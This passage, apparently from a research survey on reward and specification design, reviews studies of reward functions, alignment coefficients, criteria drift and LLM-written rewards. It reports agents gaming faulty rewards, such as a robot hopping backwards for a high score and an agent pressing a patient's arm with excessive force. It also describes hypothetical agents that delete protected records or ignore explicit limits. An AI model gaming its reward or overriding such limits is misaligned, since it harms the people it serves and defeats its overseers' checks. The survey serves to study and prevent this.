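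Luck probably lowered the correlations too, since each score was an average of only ten runs. The scores also count steps during training, so they favour reward functions that agents learn from quickly. Two functions with the same best behaviour can therefore rank far apart. The correlations are strong evidence that a reward function's usefulness for training depends on the learner, but weaker evidence about whether it specifies the right goal.

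Booth and colleagues call this dependence overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but not new data. Let $M$ be the true measure of success, $D_1$ the learners and environments the designer tried, and $D$ the full range that matters. A reward function $r_1$ is overfit to $D_1$ if some other function $r_2$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{r_1, D_1}[M] > \mathbb{E}_{r_2, D_1}[M] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{r_1, D}[M] < \mathbb{E}_{r_2, D}[M].$$

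Here $\mathbb{E}_{r, D}[M]$ is the average success of agents trained on $r$ across the conditions in $D$. In words, $r_1$ looked better in the trials but is worse overall.

### Thirty experts try it

The team then gave 30 people an hour each to train the best agent they could. All had used reinforcement learning in research or taken a course that covered it in depth, and most were doctoral students. They chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and submitted their best combination. The designers of the ten best agents would earn a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 got a 4-by-4 one.

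For each submission, Booth and colleagues computed the best behaviour under the participant's reward function, so poor learning couldn't cause a failure, and compared it with the best behaviour under [0, 0, 1, 1]. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, and the other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task.

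Designers may have missed some of these failures by chance. The game placed the food and water at random for each new agent, and 4 of the 12 possible layouts put them in opposite corners, which is the hard case. If all layouts were equally likely, someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance ($(2/3)^3$) of never seeing it. Booth and colleagues take the failures as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function only as evidence of the goal.

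They also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout. Fifteen of them had discarded a function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of DDQN, PPO and A2C. With DDQN, for example, participant P20's discarded function [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] gave 138,092 steps without hunger, while the submitted one, [−5, 15, 5, 100], gave 1,031.

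P20's loss was huge, but the test also counted much smaller ones. "Clearly better" meant a difference of 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or an average of 4 steps in each 200-step episode, and a participant could reach that threshold with any of several discarded functions and any of three algorithms. The researchers also ignored the algorithm and settings that each participant had submitted. A reward function tailored to one learner is a problem only if someone uses it with another, as when the company changes its model and keeps the old reward.

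Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and often kept editing after finding one that encoded the task. Almost all (97%) used reward shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the reward function [0, 0, 1, 1].

### A reasonable-looking reward that fails

Participant P25 submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. P25 gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, as the best state, and −1 to being both, as the worst. P25 considered thirst worse than hunger, and so gave 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty. With these values, an agent scores highest by staying at the water and drinking forever.

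A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food and water are 9 steps apart, the greatest distance on the smaller grid, and the agent reaches the food without getting thirsty. It then eats for 10 steps on average before it gets thirsty.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 | 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × (−1) = −9 |
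| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 29 | 2.65 |

The trip earns about 0.09 points per step, while an agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 but never eats.

This estimate ignores discounting and the end of the episode, and it assumes that an agent drinking at every step never becomes thirsty. It also overstates the value of the trip, because the agent has only a 39% chance ($0.9^9$) of walking 9 steps without becoming thirsty. If it turns back whenever it becomes thirsty on the way, its average falls to about −0.08. If an agent at the water also had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, staying there would earn 0.17, which is still better than walking.

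When food and water are only 3 steps apart, the agent earns about 0.32 per step by walking, even after allowing for thirst on the way, and 0.3 by staying. A designer who saw only layouts like this could watch the agent eat and conclude that the reward function was fine.

P25 had scored each state by how good it was. This would work if the agent chose one state, once, but rewards add up over time. An agent that can stay for 200 steps in a state with a reward of 0.3 collects 60 points, while a state with a reward of 1 may be a poor choice if getting back to it takes nine steps at −1 each. In the study, 83% of participants scored states this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit each state.

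Lowering the 0.3 to 0 would not repair P25's function. Staying at the water would then earn 0, but walking would average about −0.20 because of the penalty on the way back. Another participant, P5, noticed this problem in their own reward function. If both hungry states score 0, walking averages about 0.20 and staying earns 0. This works because, under the goal, all hungry steps count the same whether or not the agent is thirsty.

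Knowing that rewards accumulate did not always help participants. P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would stay at the water collecting it instead of looking for food. P23's submitted function still gave that state a reward of 0.5, and the function failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

The study covers one toy game and an hour's work, mostly by students, so it can't show how often professional teams make such errors. But published reward functions contain similar errors. Knox reports that seven of nine reward functions from research on self-driving cars give a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to leaving the car parked. In his example, a car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for crashing, for a total of 3, while a parked car gets 0. Designers can find this error without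 training an agent, by writing down two outcomes, one clearly better than the other, and adding up the rewards for each.

### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, extends this check to many outcomes. A person ranks some trajectories, meaning complete runs of an agent, or compares them in pairs. A program then ranks the same runs by their return under the proposed reward function and discount factor. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define the coefficient as

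$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The result is a version of Kendall's tau, so it runs from −1 to 1.

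In their example, a safe drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked, so this pair is in the wrong order. The other five pairs are in the right order, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

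The coefficient is also unaffected by one harmless kind of shaping, in which a designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an endless run, all the potentials cancel in the discounted sum except that of the starting state. The return changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, so runs that start in the same state keep their order. The designer can give the agent hints in this form without changing the goal.

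In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, aiming to match an expert's ranking of 12 runs, which they could watch on video. Each participant worked under three conditions. When they saw only the reward functions, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. Average workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.19 with the reward functions alone, 1.96 with the coefficient, and 1.83 with the coefficient and chart.

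Choosing between two finished functions is much easier than writing one, though. The "expert" ranking also contained no mistakes, because it came from the game's own measure of success, and the comparison left out the time a real expert would need to rank the runs.

The follow-up was closer to real design work. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had 11 practitioners set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. As they changed the weights, all of them saw the return of each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on the final weights:

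| | Without the coefficient (5 people) | With it (6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Landings on the pad | 20% | 63% |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 4.07 | 2.81 |
| Average rounds of tuning | 50 | 44 |

Results varied widely within each group. Four of the five people without the coefficient produced agents that never landed on the pad, and the fifth produced agents that almost always did. Of the six people with it, three had almost perfect results and one failed completely. The difference in landings between the groups was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

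The coefficients were a poor guide to success in the middle of the range. Reward functions with coefficients of 0.61 and 0.68 never led to a landing on the pad, while others with 0.62 and 0.64 led to one at least 99% of the time. One participant gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This reward function had one of the higher coefficients, 0.73, but led to a landing on the pad only 17% of the time. An agent trained on it may rarely reach a first safe landing by luck, or it may learn to land safely somewhere else. Ranking finished runs does not show whether an agent can learn from the reward, so it can't replace training an agent.

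### Turning the score into a training objective

Since 44 rounds of tuning is still a lot of work, Muslimani and colleagues also had a program learn the weights. It cannot easily maximise the coefficient directly. A small change in a weight usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the score stays flat and gives no hint of which way to go. Soft-TAC replaces the count of right and wrong pairs with a smooth curve:

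$$\tilde\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\,\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2))\big)\Big], \qquad \text{loss} = 1-\tilde\sigma_{\text{TAC}}.$$

$G(\tau_1)$ and $G(\tau_2)$ are the returns of the two runs, and $y$ is 1 if the person preferred $\tau_1$ and −1 otherwise. The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply. When the gap in returns is wide, a pair adds almost 0 to the loss if the returns match the person's preference and almost 2 if they contradict it. As $\alpha$ grows, the curve approaches a step and the formula approaches the original coefficient, provided there are no ties.

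If the reward function ranks a pair opposite to the person's label by 3 points, the slope of Soft-TAC's loss with $\alpha = 1$ is about 0.01, so the pair hardly affects the next change to the weights. Under cross-entropy, the usual method, the slope is about 0.95. Soft-TAC is better if the person mislabelled the pair, because a few mistakes can't pull the weights away from what the other pairs support.

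But a pair that the reward function gets badly wrong may also reveal something the function omits. If 2% of the manager's comparisons involved refund claims and the learned reward ranked all of them the wrong way round by a wide margin, Soft-TAC would treat them much as it treats accidental clicks, because its loss cannot distinguish a person's error from a rare case that matters.

Agents trained on Soft-TAC's rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, though this difference was not statistically significant. Agents trained on the game's standard reward function landed there 100% of the time. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained with either method scored only about 40% as high as agents trained on the true reward.

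The clearest gains came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where agents averaged 270.7 seconds per lap with rewards learned using Soft-TAC and 277.7 with rewards learned using cross-entropy. The comparisons used to learn these rewards covered 19 of the game's 552 cars. The agents drove all 552, so the learned goal carried over to new cars, though all the racing took place on one track.

### Judging results changes what people want

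In Hungry Thirsty the goal never changed, and participants had to revise only the reward function. Principals often revise the goal as well. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners write automatic checks for a language model's work. The model had to pick up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe each name in a sentence, without listing hashtags. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selected the checks that best agreed with their marks.

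Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered many of them through the grading itself, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they decided that only most of the items had to be proper nouns.

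Another participant noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether that broke the rule against hashtags. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. People disagreed about this rule. One wanted the answer to leave out Nike entirely, and another wanted it to keep the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which only looked for the symbol.

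Some of these changes are clearly improvements. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, a 2026 study of another scoring tool, a user who was already scoring blood loss added the patient's age after noticing that children tolerate blood loss less well. The user presumably already knew this, as the manager knew about refunds, but needed a case as a reminder.

The change from "all" to "most" is harder to judge. The participants may have realised that one stray word does no harm, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could achieve. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt. In that study, both experts and lay users gave less weight to some concerns after seeing outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. Language models that wrote criteria also tended to fit the criteria to the outputs they were shown.

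One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether people would keep the new criterion if they had a better model. A child's age would matter whichever model did the scoring, but people might drop a tolerance for stray words once a model stopped producing them.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle even with more time, and compare them with legal standards, which courts keep refining as new cases arrive. Their study can't show whether they are right, because participants had at most 40 minutes and only three went back to revise their criteria in a further round. *ValiAssist* (2026), on a tool for teachers who check automatic feedback, warns that with more revision, criteria accumulate and may overlap or contradict one another.

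### Blaming the worker or the instructions

When people who post small jobs for online workers get poor results, they can change the workers or change the instructions. *Prototype Tasks* (2017) argues that these requesters tend to blame workers for poor results caused by their own task designs, which may, for instance, leave out unusual cases and examples. It proposes giving each new task to a few workers first, letting them comment, and then revising it. In the paper's field experiment, tasks revised this way produced better work than the originals. The improvement may have come as much from the workers' comments as from their failures, since requesters received both.

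*In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) passes on cheaper advice, that requesters should label some of the data themselves before posting a task. The manager could sort 50 old records by hand and decide what to do with any refund claims among them.

*Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2012) kept the task fixed and tried to improve the workers. People wrote reviews of products they owned. Some assessed their own reviews against a checklist, and others received an expert's assessment. An expert rated later reviews 6.35 out of 9 with self-assessment, 6.01 with expert assessment and 5.69 with neither. More people dropped out of the groups with assessment, so part of the gain may come from weaker workers leaving. This kind of feedback also can't cover anything the checklist leaves out.

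### Keeping what a trial teaches without fitting the trial

Suppose the manager runs the agent on a copy of 500 old records from one region and finds that it has deleted about ten with open refund claims. The manager adds "keep any record with status code RC", the code for a refund claim in that region. The trial has exposed an omission that the manager had missed even when rereading the instruction. But if another region marks its claims differently, the new rule will protect none of them. "Keep any record we need to answer a customer" would have been less precise, but it would have applied in both regions.

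The trial could also miss rarer problems. If 0.2% of records belong to customers with a warranty dispute, a sample of 500 has about a 63% chance of including at least one. A manager who fixes the refund claims and then sees a clean run may become more confident while still being just as wrong about warranties.

A standard defence against overfitting in machine learning is to set some cases aside and test on them only after the revisions are done. The manager could test on records from another region, perhaps with a different model. The designer of a reward function could train an agent with an algorithm that was not used in the design. Knox also advises designers to keep shaping rewards, which act as hints, separate from the true reward and to plot both during training to see when the shaping reward rises while the true reward falls.

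Criteria drift makes this defence less reliable. If the manager marked the set-aside cases before learning to care about warranties, the marks reflect the old goal, and an agent that follows the new one will seem to fail. Somebody has to mark the cases again, and once the manager has used them to revise the goal, they are no longer an independent test of it.

None of these experiments measures whether revision helps overall. Booth and colleagues' figure of 53% is for the reward functions that participants submitted, and a fair test would compare those with each person's first attempt. Half of the participants pointed out an error before changing their reward function, so revision was often more than guesswork. There is stronger evidence about where revision goes wrong. People fix only the failures they see in the layouts, learners and outputs they happen to try.

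## Experiments on programs that help revise a specification

A program can look for failures that people miss when they revise a specification by trial and error, or it can take over the revision. Most such programs repeatedly propose a specification, produce behaviour from it, find a case that might reveal a fault, get a judgement on that case and revise the specification.

The judgement limits what the loop can discover. Suppose a program tunes the reward for the records agent and counts a change as an improvement whenever the agent deletes more old records. It could run for a thousand rounds without learning that refund claims matter, because losing them never lowers the count. Researchers have taken the judgement from several places:

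| What the program revises | The case it looks for | Where the judgement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A temporal logic formula | A run on which two candidate formulas disagree | A user accepts or rejects the run |
| The weights in a reward function | A situation where plausible weights lead to different behaviour | A designer writes a reward for it |
| A correction to a reward function | A trained agent's run beside a reference run | A person picks the better run |
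| The code of a reward function | The best of many trained agents | Usually a fixed task score |
| A robot's plan | Sample runs that satisfy a generated formula | A language model and a model checker |
| An agent's standing instructions | Failed test cases | Expected answers |

### Choosing between formulas

Students who struggled to write temporal logic were much better at judging whether a given run fits a formula. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) ask even less of the user, who only accepts or rejects example runs and never sees a formula. Their program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the answers so far and takes one of the smallest as its current guess. It then picks a rival formula and asks the user about a run that satisfies only one of the two. Either answer rules out one of them, and the program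 removes it along with every other formula that conflicts with the answer. If no run can separate the two, they mean the same thing, and the program drops the rival without asking.

Suppose the program has four candidates for the rule that connects deletions and backups:

| Formula | Meaning | Delete, then back up | Back up, then delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{backup}$ | A backup happens at some point | Allowed | Allowed |
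| $\mathbf{G}(\mathit{delete} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{backup})$ | A backup accompanies or follows every deletion | Allowed | Forbidden |
| $\neg\mathit{delete}\ \mathbf{U}\ \mathit{backup}$ | No deletion happens until there is a backup | Forbidden | Allowed |
| $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{delete}$ | No deletion ever happens | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The manager rejects the first run, which removes the first two formulas, and accepts the second run, which removes the last. Only the "until" formula is left. A fifth candidate, $(\neg\mathit{delete}\ \mathbf{U}\ \mathit{backup}) \vee \mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{delete}$, would also have fit both answers. It lets the agent skip the backup as long as it deletes nothing, which is how many students misread "until". The program could distinguish these two formulas by showing the manager a run in which the agent neither makes a backup nor deletes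 anything.

The user has to see some bad runs. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) explains that the smallest formula that fits a set of only good runs is "true", which allows everything. The program therefore could not learn what to forbid from a log of last year's successful clean-ups. The formula's size also matters, because a long enough formula can just list the differences between the good and bad examples, which makes it useless for new runs.

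Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas, 20 with arbitrary runs and 16 in simulated environments such as a taxi service. When the program compared its guess with every other remaining candidate, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 trials. It needed an average of 16.2 answers with arbitrary runs and 12.5 in the environments, counting the answers for an initial sample of ten runs. For the largest targets, it generated about 3.9 million formulas and needed 20.9 answers. So few answers can be enough because halving 3.9 million candidates until one is left takes only 22 steps.

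Stopping early saved too few answers to justify the lost accuracy. When the program compared its guess with only the first three rivals, it needed 0.7 fewer answers on average with arbitrary runs and 3.8 fewer in the environments, but it found the target in only 92 of 100 and 40 of 80 trials, respectively. The three rivals were often other ways of writing the current guess. Random testing did not reliably catch these failures. In the environments, 300 random test runs exposed only 21 of 135 wrong formulas, and the formulas they missed gave the wrong verdict on at most about 0.2% of random runs. Such rare errors can still matter, because an agent that loses data only in a rare situation would also pass random testing.

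These experiments used a simulated user that never made mistakes. If a person mislabelled 2% of runs, all 16 answers would be right only about 72% of the time, and one wrong answer can permanently remove the correct formula. The revision program can also ask for hints through plain-language questions such as "Is something required missing?" Correct hints reduced the number of answers needed by up to 16%. When the program used wrong hints to exclude formulas, its success rate fell to between 54% and 74%, but wrong hints did no harm when they affected only the order in which it compared formulas.

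The program also needs a list of events to build formulas from. If the list contains only "delete" and "backup", no formula or example run can include a refund claim, so the manager has to think of refund claims first.

### Searching for situations where a reward fails

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, apply a similar idea to reward functions. As in inverse reward design, their program treats each reward function the designer writes as evidence about the true weights $w$. It then searches a set of possible environments for the one where the designer's next answer would teach it most:

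$$f(M) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(w \mid \text{the designer's reward for } M)\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If all plausible weights lead to the same behaviour in environment $M$, we can't use the designer's answer to tell them apart, and $f(M)$ is zero. If they lead to different behaviour, the current reward may well be wrong in $M$. The program therefore tends to find failures without searching for them directly.

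In the earlier example, Alice never pictured lava, so the program might show her a map that contains some. But $f$ measures only how much the program would learn, not how much a mistake would matter. After Alice's first answer, the robot was 95% sure about grass and 98% sure about lava. Settling the question about grass would gain about 0.29 bits and settling the one about lava about 0.14, so the program would ask about grass first. Yet a mistake about grass could lose 3 points on Alice's map, while a mistake about lava could lose 94 on the new map. He and Dragan avoid this particular problem by treating all weights as equally likely at the start, which would make the robot less sure about lava than about grass.

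The experiments tested the method in a simple driving simulator, where a car has to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward weighs six features, including speed and distance from obstacles. With simulated designers, the method led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. In one case, the current reward made the car crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars, which a designer looking for hard cases would probably have skipped.

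Fourteen robotics experts, all from He and Dragan's institution, then designed rewards over four rounds. The researchers counted how often the resulting cars broke any of seven rules, such as not hitting anything and not leaving the road. Cars whose rewards were designed with the method broke the rules least often. The program also found cases that these rules would have missed, including cars that passed very close to others without touching them. The experts gave some of these cases their highest failure ratings.

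In this method, a person makes the judgement, and if they notice something new, the designer can add a feature to the reward. But the program can search only the environments it is given. If a test database contained no refund claims, no one would find out from it that the agent deletes them.

### Correcting a reward by comparing runs

It takes more skill to write a reward function for each new environment than to say which of two runs is better. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's original reward function and learn a correction $g$ from such comparisons:

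$$\hat r(s, a, s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s').$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. In each round, the program trains an agent on the current reward and pairs the agent's runs with runs from a reference policy, such as an older system. A person picks the better run in each pair, and the program adjusts $g$.

Suppose the records agent earns 1 point per deletion, without discounting. It deletes all 20,000 old records, including 400 with open refund claims. The company's old tool deletes only 15,000 but leaves those 400 alone, and the manager prefers its run. The reward therefore scores the agent's run 5,000 points higher than the one the manager prefers. Raising the reward for the old tool's run would fix the ranking, but it might also teach the agent to keep 4,600 records that are safe to delete. The method is biased towards lowering the reward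 for the rejected run instead. If the whole correction applied to the 400 records with open claims, the reward for deleting each one would have to fall by more than 12.5 points. A single comparison doesn't show that those deletions were the problem, so the program needs more comparisons to determine where the correction belongs. The method is designed to leave the original reward unchanged where it already agrees with the manager.

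Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used four simulated tasks with faulty rewards:

- Pandemic policy: the reward omits the political cost of lockdowns, so the agent keeps strict rules even when infections are low.
- Insulin: the reward puts the cost of treatment first, and the agent sacrifices the patient's health.
- Traffic: the reward is average speed, so automated cars block a slip road to keep other cars off the motorway.
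- Tomatoes: visiting a sprinkler makes all the plants look watered, so the agent never waters them all.

The repaired rewards produced agents that did better than the reference policy in all four tasks. By the end, the method also matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, even with a random reference policy.

However, a program made the comparisons using the true reward, with some random errors. A real person would have to judge whole runs, which last 5,760 steps in the insulin task, and notice whatever matters in them. The repaired insulin reward was also still a proxy, because training on it for long enough made the patient's results worse.

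### Rewards that language models write and revise

A fixed score can replace the person in the loop. The best-known example is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which gave the language model GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and the program trained an agent on each and kept the one with the best task score. It then told GPT-4 how each part of that reward had changed during training and asked for 16 new versions. Five rounds and five restarts produced 400 reward functions per task. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, even though the training settings had been tuned for the human rewards.

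Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the task score may not match what people want. In one experiment, instead of using the score, a person described what was wrong with the way a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting gait was a little slower than the one Eureka had found with the score, but a large majority of 20 users preferred it. Ma and colleagues judged it safer and more stable.

Most later work has improved the search for reward functions. *RF-Agent* (2026) explores a tree of possible reward functions. *R²E* (2026) keeps a pool of the best ones, so a bad revision doesn't lose earlier gains. *MLREF* (2026) recombines parts of rewards that worked before and reports gains of 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation over earlier language-model methods. But a better search doesn't help if the score is wrong. For example, RF-Agent's prompt asks the model for a reward function with "a higher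 task score", regardless of what that score leaves out.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows that agents can score well while behaving badly. It compares six methods with equal training budgets and tests 30 design choices separately. Only four of these choices clearly helped. Two of the paper's authors also rated videos of the trained agents. Of 67 agents trained to control a humanoid robot, nine scored above 75% of the maximum, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed wildly instead of walking. The researchers then programmed one robot to hop backwards and another to rock in place, and these got similar scores. In another task, a high-scoring agent that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch pressed on the simulated arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

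Two raters are very few, but they are enough to recognize that an agent hopping backwards isn't walking. More rounds of revision would not have fixed these agents, because they scored well.

Some methods instead use a vision-language model, which can interpret images, to judge the runs. One of these ranked above all but one of the earlier methods that had access to the task score. But the model can miss things, because a video doesn't show how hard a robot presses. The human raters' judgments of whether a task was complete correlated strongly with the score for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78), but only weakly for tasks with patients (0.36) and humanoids (0.26).

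A program can also compare the reward with a separate measure of success. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a program issues a warning when the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, since the agent may be collecting reward without doing the task. In a grid game where the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, agents given the revised rewards succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for agents rewarded only for reaching the goal.

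Much of that gain seems to come from telling the language model about common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues gave three models the same advice before their first attempt, revision brought no statistically significant benefit in any of six comparisons. The warnings also did not work as intended in running tasks, which have no clear line between success and failure.

### Checking a plan against a generated formula

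In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) built a similar loop for farm robots that take requests in plain language. One language model turns the request into a plan, and another separately turns the request into a temporal logic formula. A program generates sample runs that satisfy the formula, and a third model, from a different company, judges whether they match the request. If they do, a model checker tests the plan against the formula by searching all of the plan's possible behaviour. Any error goes back to the model that presumably made it, for up to ten retries per mission.

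The first two models share only the number of tasks each has identified, because the researchers found that sharing more made one model copy the other's interpretation. The system succeeded in 63 of 70 attempts, five on each of 14 missions. It detected 16 conflicts after the first two models had agreed on the number of tasks, and resolved ten of them.

One request was to "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings in total or two for each tree. The third model rejected the first interpretation, and the system tried another. The system never asked the person who wrote the request what they meant, so the final interpretation was still a guess.

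The loop is good at finding disagreements between the plan and the formula, but it can miss a requirement that both omit. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, but the check covered only the sequence of actions. A planting mission of this length was counted as a success in all five attempts, although a robot that followed a 300-foot row along the field's length or width would leave the field. Nothing in the request prompted the models to require that the robot stay in the field until it was done. A model could have written this requirement as $\neg\mathit{outside}\ \mathbf{U}\ \mathit{finished}$, even though the system's restricted logic has no "always" operator.

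### Finding what a design leaves out

Language models can also review a specification before anyone acts on it. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests this with 58 design proposals from software projects such as Linux and Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. An agent gets a proposal's first draft, along with the project's code and past proposals, and must find faults and suggest revisions. The answer key comes from the experts who reviewed the real proposal.

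One Kubernetes draft proposed a way to schedule groups of processes that must run together. Suppose two groups each need four graphics processors and only four are available. Under the draft, the scheduler could reserve two for each group, and neither could start. The draft also didn't specify whether one group in an application could start if another had to wait. A careful reader can find the first problem by working through the draft's rules, but can find the second only by thinking of a question the draft doesn't cover.

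The best of 23 agents, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, scored 0.447 out of 1, and 35.6% of the experts' criteria were not met by any agent. Omissions made up 58% of the faults, but agents found only 22.8% of them on average, the lowest rate for any type of fault. The records agent might likewise be more likely to notice that "old" is vague than to notice that the instruction doesn't mention refund claims.

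Even when agents correctly identified a fault, their revisions met only 47% of the related criteria, or 60% for the best agent. Agents also used 36 to 65% of their tool calls to read code and only 6 to 16% on past proposals and discussions, where projects often record the reasons for their choices. *SLR-Eval* suggests that more time on past discussions might help, but doesn't test this.

The scores probably understate what agents can contribute, because agents get no credit for valid objections that the experts didn't raise. The standard is also demanding, since each discussion involved 15 reviewers on average. Still, a principal can't rely on these agents to find everything a specification leaves out.

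### Rewriting instructions after failures

Many agents have a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to every mission. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) attributes many agent failures to ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting instructions and lists rewriting them as one remedy. In *Simplicity is Enough* (2026), a language model rewrites the prompt. The model compares the agent's wrong answers with the expected ones, groups the failures by the kind of reasoning error and makes small edits. It must never copy test cases into the prompt. This rule is meant to prevent overfitting, a mistake human designers make.

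New instructions in a prompt can also make an agent fail cases it used to handle. The rewriting model in *SePO* (2026) looks for such cases, then tries to identify which added instruction made the agent invent rules or skip steps.

Some failures have causes other than the agent's instructions. Before revising a prompt that several agents share, *CEPO* (2026) separates the failures that a revision could fix from those that arise in a single agent or from missing evidence. *AT-AT* (2026) revises the agent's tools instead of its instructions. If the records agent deletes refund claims because its search tool doesn't display them, the company needs to fix the tool.

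The expected answers determine what counts as a failure. *Simplicity is Enough* forbids the rewriting model to change them, which makes sense because the model could otherwise raise its score by making the test easier. But this also keeps any mistakes in the answers from being corrected. Suppose the manager's expected answer is "delete" for every record without a purchase for three years. An agent that stops to ask about an open refund claim would fail, and the rewriting model might remove the instruction that made it ask. That would raise the score while making the agent worse. The manager could catch this by reading the agent's questions before counting them as failures.

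## Experiments on agents given incomplete instructions

Suppose the records agent deletes a record with an open refund claim. It may not have noticed that the instruction didn't cover this case, or it may have noticed and guessed wrong. Or the manager may have told it to keep records with open claims, and it deleted the record anyway. The customer loses the claim in all three cases, but the remedies differ. An agent that overlooks gaps in its instructions has to get better at spotting them, one that guesses needs to ask more often, and one that ignores clear limits needs restraints that don't depend on its judgement.

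*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes choosing the wrong tool for a clear instruction from guessing what an unclear one means. If a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel and it sends him money instead, it has chosen the wrong tool. If the user asks it to "handle" a request and it pays the user's overdue tickets, it has picked one of several plausible readings without evidence for it. The paper calls a request underspecified when its words and context together don't determine what the agent should do. "Clean up the old customer records" might be almost complete at a company with a written retention policy, but badly underspecified at one without.

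### Removing information from tasks that agents can do

Most experiments on this subject take a task that agents can already do and remove part of the instruction. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made 285 incomplete tasks this way from three existing test sets, which cover office work in a simulated company, code repair, and the use of online tools.

A language model first marks each piece of information that could be removed. It rates how much harm a wrong value would do (criticality) and how easily an agent could work out the right one (guessability), each as 0, 0.5 or 1. The priority for removal is

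$$\text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}).$$

The name of a required output file scores 1, because the task fails without it and nobody could guess it. An input file that the agent might find by listing a folder scores 0.5. The model then deletes the chosen piece or replaces it with a vague phrase such as "the file".

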